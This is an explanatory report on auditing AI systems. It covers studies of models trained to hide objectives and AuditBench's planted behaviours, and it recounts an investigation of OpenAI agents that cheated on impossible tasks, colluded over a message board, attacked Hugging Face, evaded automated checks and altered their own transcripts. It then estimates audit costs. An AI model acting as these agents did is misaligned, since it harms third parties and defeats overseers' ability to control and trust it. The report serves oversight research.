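All these tests start with a suspected cause, but an investigator may not have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how well people can find a cause that nobody has pointed out. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when the graders' scores were wrong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

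The three teams that found the model's hidden objective had access to its weights and training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not succeed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data for documents about the reward models' mistakes, which an outside investigator could rarely do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

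Such exercises need skilled people, and nobody who has learned the answer can take part again. Language models can replace the human teams. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an automated investigator the same model to examine. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. When it failed, it had often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

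AuditBench is a broader test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One copy flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes programs that pass tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

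The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most trials it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

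| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

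The three best tools each use another language model to write a wide range of prompts, and none of them looks inside the network. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where it could use raw text continuation with its own prompts, it never did.

Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For that group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1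 points.

This is consistent with the result of the human exercise. AuditBench's tools for examining a model's internals work on the model's activations, and none of them searches its training data. The comparison also depends on the investigator's skill. In one case, a tool for reading features pointed to programming problems and their input formats, a clue closely related to the planted habit of cheating on tests. The investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable model or an experienced programmer might have recognised the clue.

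The tool meant to make models more honest calls for particular caution because it often led them to report faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads. If a model reports a fault after someone changes its activations, that report is therefore another explanation to test. One check is to make the same change to a model known not to have the fault and see whether it reports the fault too.

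The success rates are generous because they count an investigation as successful if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Even with the best tool, all ten were wrong 42 per cent of the time. In AuditBench, the researchers could pick out a correct guess because they already knew the answer, but in a real case an investigator would have to run a causal test on each of the ten.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal patterns. They also note that their main results come from a single base model. The task differs from most incident audits, where the investigator already knows what the system did and needs to find out why.

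### Why a matching answer is weak proof

A natural way to check an automated investigator that explains a network's internal workings is to test it on a network that human experts have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that a match with the experts' explanation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Researchers built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six tasks from published research. In one, a small model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the parts of the model that produce this answer, most of them attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. The agent had to work out what each part did. It proposed explanations, designed experiments and revised its explanations, making an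 average of 14.2 tool calls per part. A second language model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

The agent was competitive with the experts, but so was a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step. The score covers only the final answer, so the agent gets no credit for testing its ideas on new sentences, which an investigator would want it to do.

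Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would have scored lower for disagreeing with the experts.

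The agent may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the study. The usual signs of copying would not have revealed Claude's memorisation, because it did not mention recognising the task during its investigation, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and it did not reproduce the published findings perfectly. On other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

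To find out whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled it. For each experiment they mixed the real result with a randomly rearranged version:

(1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

At α = 0 the evidence is intact, and at α = 1 it is meaningless. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, but the experiment cannot show whether the agent could still see the pattern through the noise or its memory filled the gaps.

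Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They exchanged every pair of heads within each task and measured how much the predictions changed, then scored each grouping by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores indicate more coherent groups. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

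The experts' published grouping for a task about coloured objects scored 0.02, so it was barely coherent by this measure. The check tests which heads belong together but not whether their description is correct, so a coherent group with the wrong label would still get a high score.

An automated analyst can guess the cause of a real incident, even though there is no published solution it could have memorized. If an assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product, the analyst could suggest hidden instructions in a document before reading any logs, because that kind of attack is familiar. The scrambling experiment suggests a way to detect this. An investigator can also give the analyst records from a run in which nothing went wrong and ask it to explain the same failure. If it gives the same explanation with equal confidence, the explanation did not depend on the evidence. If it gives the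 explanation only for the real records, the investigator can remove the suspect document and rerun the assistant to see whether the recommendations stop.

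## Investigating long runs by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and continues. Software records these steps and the agent's instructions in a transcript. An investigator who wants to remove a suspect document and rerun the agent must first find the step at which the document mattered, and the transcript may be very long. A transcript of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

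In July and August 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for ways to cheat. Most already had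 the correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for information about the program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. It detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

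### Seven questions and three visits

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, would work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the other one.

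| Question | Preliminary answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95 per cent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model (about 5 per cent) |
| What were their instructions? | To break into a program through one specified weakness; the instructions said that other methods would fail |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up a message board on 8 July and attacked from 11 July; activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July |
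| What was their reasoning? | They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | They often reasoned about evading automated checks, and rarely about evading people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale, with shared tools and a division of labour |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because tasks with no valid solution led agents to look for ways to cheat |

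Investigators can use logs to establish which model ran and what instructions it received. Their conclusions about how an agent reasoned and whether it concealed anything are less certain because they depend on the agent's reasoning text, which can leave out what influenced the model.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board, and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. Most were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two more visits, on 5–6 and 15–16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in all.

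On the second visit, the investigators tested how much their transcripts were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched their 285 or so transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found three. OpenAI later found six. When it repeated the test on roughly 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them. The transcripts therefore covered a minority of the attack, although OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion.

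For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, and supplied 1,196. The investigators repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The test is a good model for other audits, because a sample of 100 can reveal a large gap in the evidence without anyone reading all of it.

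The investigators first took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in a project. On the third visit, the fuller evidence showed them that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to many others. Cotra told the New York Times, in an interview republished by The Indian Express, that the team had learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. The inquiry would have missed this if it had ended after the two days originally planned.

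### Putting the events in order

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on its time and computing power. To put the actions of different agents in order, the investigators used moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance after asking its computer for the date. They spread the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, they dated step 60 to

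10:00 + (60 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) × 30 minutes = 10:10

The logs did not record a time for every action, so the missing times had to be estimated. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster together, so the test is a weak check on stretches of a transcript where they are rare. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and these agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

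The transcripts were also incomplete because some of the agents' virtual computers had reset during the runs, erasing a small amount of recent activity. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that the agents had altered. The investigators found only alterations that were small and obvious tests, but could not rule out others that left no visible trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

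Hugging Face's records offer a partial check on the agents' transcripts. The company reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. An attacking agent may be able to alter the logs on its own computer, but it would also have to alter the victim's logs to make the two accounts match.

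### Ten minutes per transcript

Three people on site for six days could work at most 18 person-days. Even at 12 hours a day, that is 216 hours, or about ten minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts. If every transcript had been only a million tokens long, reading them all once would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The analysis also used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, by the investigators' estimate. OpenAI supplied the credits free of charge. The average cost was

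$400,000 ÷ 1,300 = about $308 per transcript

although some of that money went on analysing the message board. Neither figure includes the investigators' work away from OpenAI, where they wrote and revised the report between visits and for ten days after the last one. They also leave out the time that OpenAI's staff spent collecting data, answering questions and reviewing drafts.

The investigators needed special access from OpenAI as well as money. Providers normally limit how much text a customer can process per minute, and OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens to 180 million and then to 400 million. Its filters against misuse for hacking also obstructed the analysis at first, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and Wijk and colleagues call this access crucial to their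 work. An outsider with the same transcripts but only an ordinary customer account could have run into both obstacles.

### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Software divided the transcripts into stretches short enough for the model to process at once. For each stretch, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up some surrounding text and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

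One search looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack. It returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine, and no agent in those cases tried to warn anyone. People can check all ten cases but not any that the search missed, so the finding that very few agents considered a warning is weaker than it sounds.

The investigators' early search for deception missed the altered records, which they found only through follow-up work and a new search aimed at tampering. The new search also missed some altered records, including those of the agent that had started the message board. Results also depended on how the question was worded. Under a narrow definition, about 20 per cent of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, using a looser definition that included some other ways of deceiving the scoring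 program.

Other mistakes were more basic. While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Like the transcripts, the agents' analysis was too long to read in full. It ran to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to understand, and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of what the searches on teamwork, large joint projects and evading security checks had produced.

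The summaries tended to be too charitable to the agents under study. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described it as a harmless diagnostic test. The analysis agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told the New York Times that the main fault of the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

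This bias is harder to correct than missing data, because an investigator who sees a gap in a chart can ask for the rest, but a summary that repeats an agent's own justification may show no sign of a problem. The bias also affects several of the main findings, since the investigators drew many of their examples from summaries they could not fully verify. They warn that the selection may make the agents appear less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

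GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught it. They add that reading about agents that had colluded might have made the model more likely to collude. Credulity and carelessness are enough to explain the errors they describe, without assuming that the model was protecting its fellow agents. Still, an inquiry should not have to assume that it wasn't when a model from another developer could repeat some of the searches. Investigators could also insert invented episodes into a few transcripts and count how many the analysis agents report, to estimate how often they omit or excuse such episodes.

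METR replies to such criticism that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI, and the reading times support this. Wijk and colleagues also accept that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident in their account of this incident than in accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Their defence therefore depends on the deadline. But even in several months, three people could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so a longer inquiry would still have needed AI to choose the passages, though it would have allowed more time to check them.

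### Explaining the motive without the model

The two published accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They had analysis agents examine 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. The analysis agents classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many in both groups. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

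The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might look for the record of an earlier attempt to copy its answer or to see how the program had scored it. The accounts also overlap, since OpenAI agrees that many agents kept going after they had the right answer because of their beliefs about the scoring program.

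A causal test could help decide between them. Someone could run the same model on the same tasks, tell half of the agents that the program checks only the answer, and see whether fewer of those agents look for information about the program. The investigators could not do this because they had no access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has broken into another company, but it also prevented anyone from rerunning those agents.

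The link between impossible tasks and the attack has the same weakness, although the evidence for it is stronger. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. But some agents with impossible tasks may never have joined the board, and only a rerun without those tasks could show whether the attack would still have happened.

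### The questions outside the agreement

The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The dates left out the first message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

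METR had proposed a fuller kind of inquiry in July, shortly before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers, so investigators would have to be selective. The table compares METR's proposal with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

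| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
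| Language models search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreement |
| Retrain without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears | Outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site, four weeks from agreement to publication |

The last two kinds of access would matter most for preventing a repeat. If training rewarded the agents for breaking out of their test environment, better isolation will contain the next model but won't remove its tendency to try to break out. METR accepts that narrower inquiries can be useful because they give the public basic facts sooner.

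OpenAI's own technical report covers some of what the agreement left out. It appeared on the same day, 26 August, and describes events from May to July in 38 pages, compared with the investigators' 91 pages on a much shorter period. In it, OpenAI also admits to missing warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. After an alert on 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the package server. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board.

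The last two of these warnings fall within the period METR and Redwood examined, but under the agreement they could not assess OpenAI's response. Outsiders therefore have only the company's account of why nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and that it is still reviewing its procedures.

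To investigate the role of training, OpenAI used language models to search the reasoning text and actions from earlier runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, it found a growing number of attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings or test the limits of the available tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. Attempts to share data with other agents through unauthorised channels also rose during the run. OpenAI believes these attempts began because it trains some models to work in teams and the habit spread to tasks they should have done alone.

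These explanations are plausible, but the evidence consists of trends during training, when many other things about a model also change. Retraining without the rewarded break-outs would test the first explanation directly. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not their job. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on the affected networks, which is a different question from why training had produced such models.

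The outside inquiry focused on Hugging Face, so it may also have missed part of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run in which another internal model, which had no part in the original attack, found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

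The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed at most 30 in the published version, which paraphrases others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model.

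Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that a company with strong incentives of its own chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They add that new models were due soon, so the world could not wait indefinitely for an explanation. This urgency conflicts with the demand for a deeper inquiry, which METR itself expects to take weeks or months. A developer could ease the conflict by holding back similar models until the inquiry ends, but that would make a thorough investigation more expensive for the developer, which has to agree to it.

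Some criticism came from close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the inquiry had covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that commercial secrecy was no excuse, because outsiders can gain access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

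In its defence, METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI answered their questions openly, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when their evidence was incomplete. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

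In a footnote, however, the investigators acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a damaging report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The statement about redactions gives readers some protection against missing facts, but readers cannot check how the emphasis changed because they have no earlier draft.

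The investigators' candour makes their findings easier to trust, and the repeated visits make it hard to believe that OpenAI was simply hiding the transcripts. The agreed scope limited the inquiry more than the redactions did, because careful work on seven questions could not answer other questions about training, safeguards and OpenAI's response. According to Jackson and Ford, Cotra herself argued after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

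## The people, time and money an audit takes

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face already studied AI agents for a living. Few organisations that might commission an audit employ such people, and most audits also need other experts. The table shows what each kind of expert would do after a network like Nubank's rejected a loan application.

| Skill | Work on a refused loan |
|---|---|
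| Model internals | Reruns the network, changes its activations and judges what an attribution graph can support |
| Data engineering | Finds the applicant's records as they stood on the day and rebuilds the network's input |
| Statistics | Decides how many other cases to compare and whether a difference could be chance |
| Evidence handling | Copies the files, records who has had them and shows that nobody altered them |
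| Knowledge of lending | Spots a wrong debt figure or a test applicant who could not exist |
| Law | Obtains access and works out which facts the legal claim depends on |

The European Union (EU) is recruiting a similar mix to enforce its AI Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Technology specialists with backgrounds in areas such as interpretability, data poisoning or auditing would investigate suspected infringements alongside lawyers. Paralegals would organise the evidence and track deadlines. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

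### Who has the skills

Knowledge of model internals is probably the scarcest skill in the table. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) classes ten organisations as working mainly on interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Together they have an estimated 122 full-time posts, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at the start-up Goodfire. The total leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which the list puts under another heading. The author guessed each figure intuitively after looking at the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and a commenter suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. Even double the estimate would be a small number, and about a third of the people counted work at Anthropic, whose models an auditor might have to investigate.

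Lawyers, statisticians and digital forensics specialists are easier to find, but few of them have investigated a deep network. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to line up AI forensics firms in advance, and to encourage such firms to develop where none exist.

Governments have hired some of the scarce specialists. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and two early hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical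 staff and £66 million a year.

The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, has lost staff and has no permanent leader. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. ABC News reports that the British institute has about eight times the funding, because it leaves out a loan that brings the American total to about $15 million this year.

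These figures overstate how many people could investigate an incident, because most of these staff have other duties. The British institute, for example, tests new models and studies their risks, and has no direct regulatory powers. Regulators of particular industries may have less expertise. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI. They also mention a bill that would have given the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, 75 new posts to make up for its lack of auditing capacity.

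Pay makes recruitment harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a congressional hearing that people who can test and evaluate models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### A formula for the cost

In its simplest form, the cost of an audit is

hours × hourly rate + computation + access

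Getting access to the evidence takes lawyers' time, travel, secure rooms and engineering work. An outsider who collects data without permission may also face legal risk. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) quotes an auditor who called this legal risk the biggest barrier, because automated collection of public data often breaks a website's terms of service.

To see what happens as the number of decisions grows, it helps to separate work that the auditors do once from work that they repeat for each decision:

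cost = A + r × (H + n × h) + C + n × c

Here n is the number of decisions examined, A is the cost of access and r is the hourly rate. H is the hours of one-time work, such as setting up replay, and h is the hours a person spends on each decision. C is one-time computation, such as training a transcoder, and c is the computation for each decision. Only the terms containing n grow as more decisions are examined. Access is usually a one-time cost, though an investigator who keeps finding gaps in the evidence may have to negotiate for it again.

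A technical expert's time costs roughly $200 an hour, based on an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, of what CAISI would need to do its job properly. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each expert, or about $350,000 with the employer's other costs, and the hourly rate assumes 1,750 working hours a year. IFP thinks senior researchers would need higher pay to turn down offers from industry, so a private firm would probably charge more.

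### Three worked cases

All the hours in these cases, and the prices of access, reruns and processor time, are assumptions. The figures show how the terms compare and are not price quotes.

Auditing one refused loan would cost about $16,000 if the lender had kept the model version and the applicant's data and was willing to cooperate. The auditors would spend 30 hours learning how the system works and setting up replay, then 10 hours checking the applicant's input, testing changes to it and writing up the result. At $200 an hour, their work would cost $8,000. Lawyers and engineers would spend another 40 hours arranging access, which adds $8,000. An hour on a graphics processor, at an assumed $3, would cover more than 300,000 reruns at the speed of Nubank's model.

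If the dispute also depends on how the model works internally, someone has to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes 210 processor-hours for a model with 2 billion weights, which would cost $630 at the same assumed price. A specialist might need 160 hours to adapt the method to a credit model. That would add $32,000 and bring the total to about $49,000, though the trace might still fail.

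Even $16,000 is more than many loans are worth, so an applicant could rarely justify paying it. Auditing further refusals by the same model costs much less, because the auditors already have access and a working replay. Twenty refusals would take 230 hours, with 30 hours of shared work and 10 hours for each refusal. Including the cost of access, the total is $54,000, or $2,700 per refusal. A lender that had set up replay in advance could reduce the cost further.

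Suppose applicants from one district suspect the lender of refusing them unfairly, and auditors run a statistical test of 10,000 decisions. They spend 120 hours assembling and cleaning the records, 100 on the analysis, 25 reading 100 randomly chosen files by hand and 35 writing the report. These 280 hours cost $56,000. The auditors also rerun each application with 100 variations, such as a different district, using less than three processor-hours. With $8,000 for access, the total is about $64,000, or $6.40 per decision.

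The cost per application is low because the auditors don't study most of the applications individually. Studying all 10,000 at 10 hours each would take 100,000 hours and cost $20 million. Adding records costs little and makes the test more sensitive. With 1,000 decisions, half of them from the district, and refusal rates around 30 per cent, the auditors would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 8 percentage points. With 10,000 decisions, they would have the same chance of detecting a gap of 2.6 points. But the test would not show why the lender refused any particular applicant.

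Suppose that 100 agent runs went wrong, each with a transcript of a million tokens. Reading them all in full would take 5,000 hours, or $1 million, so the auditors use language models to find the important passages. At the average cost in the Hugging Face inquiry, where OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits, this comes to about $300 per transcript, or $30,000 in all. People then spend two hours per transcript checking what the models found, and another 280 hours in total putting events in order, testing causes and writing the report. For the causal tests, the auditors rerun the agent 600 times from the disputed step, which adds $6,000 at an assumed $10 a run. Access costs another $32,000 because the auditors have to agree terms with both the firm that deployed the agent and the model's provider.

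| | One refused loan | 10,000 loan decisions | 100 agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work (assumed) | 40 | 280 | 480 |
| Labour at $200 an hour | $8,000 | $56,000 | $96,000 |
| Computation (assumed prices) | $3 | $8 | $36,000 |
| Access (assumed) | $8,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | about $16,000 | about $64,000 | about $164,000 |

With 1,000 transcripts instead of 100, the agent audit would cost about $794,000. Nearly nine tenths of that would pay for reading by language models and checking by people, the two costs that grow with the number of transcripts. A regulator investigating several such incidents would soon run short of money. Investigating the 44 incidents METR documented by July 2026, at $164,000 each, would cost about $7.2 million, nearly three quarters of the American center's annual $10 million.

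The totals leave out the audited company's staff time, the cost of storing evidence before anyone needed it, and any court appearances. They hold only if the evidence still exists.

### What published budgets cover

The European Commission spent €50.11 million in 2024 on supervising large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), including €15.23 million on staff, according to official figures. That money pays for many kinds of work, so the total doesn't show what a single investigation costs. The platforms also have to commission and pay for their own independent audits, and reliable figures for those fees are hard to find.

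A DSA audit checks whether a platform has met its obligations, whereas an after-the-fact audit tries to explain, for example, why its software recommended a particular video to a particular teenager. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticises even the compliance work in most of the first reports, which appeared at the end of 2024 and came mainly from the four largest accounting firms. The auditors left gaps, seemed reluctant to interpret the law and rarely made a meaningful assessment of the wider risks of recommender systems, which choose what users see.

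New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit, which compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The audit resembles the statistical test of 10,000 decisions but makes a narrower set of comparisons, fixed in advance. It does not have to show why the tool rejected any one candidate or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Its fee would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of investigating a single rejection.

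### Whether audits will get cheaper

Automation has already reduced some of the costs that grow with the number of decisions. Language models can label attribution graphs for a small fraction of the cost of a researcher's time, and they can read more transcripts than any team could. If this continues, h will fall for many kinds of audit, and the price of computation may fall as well.

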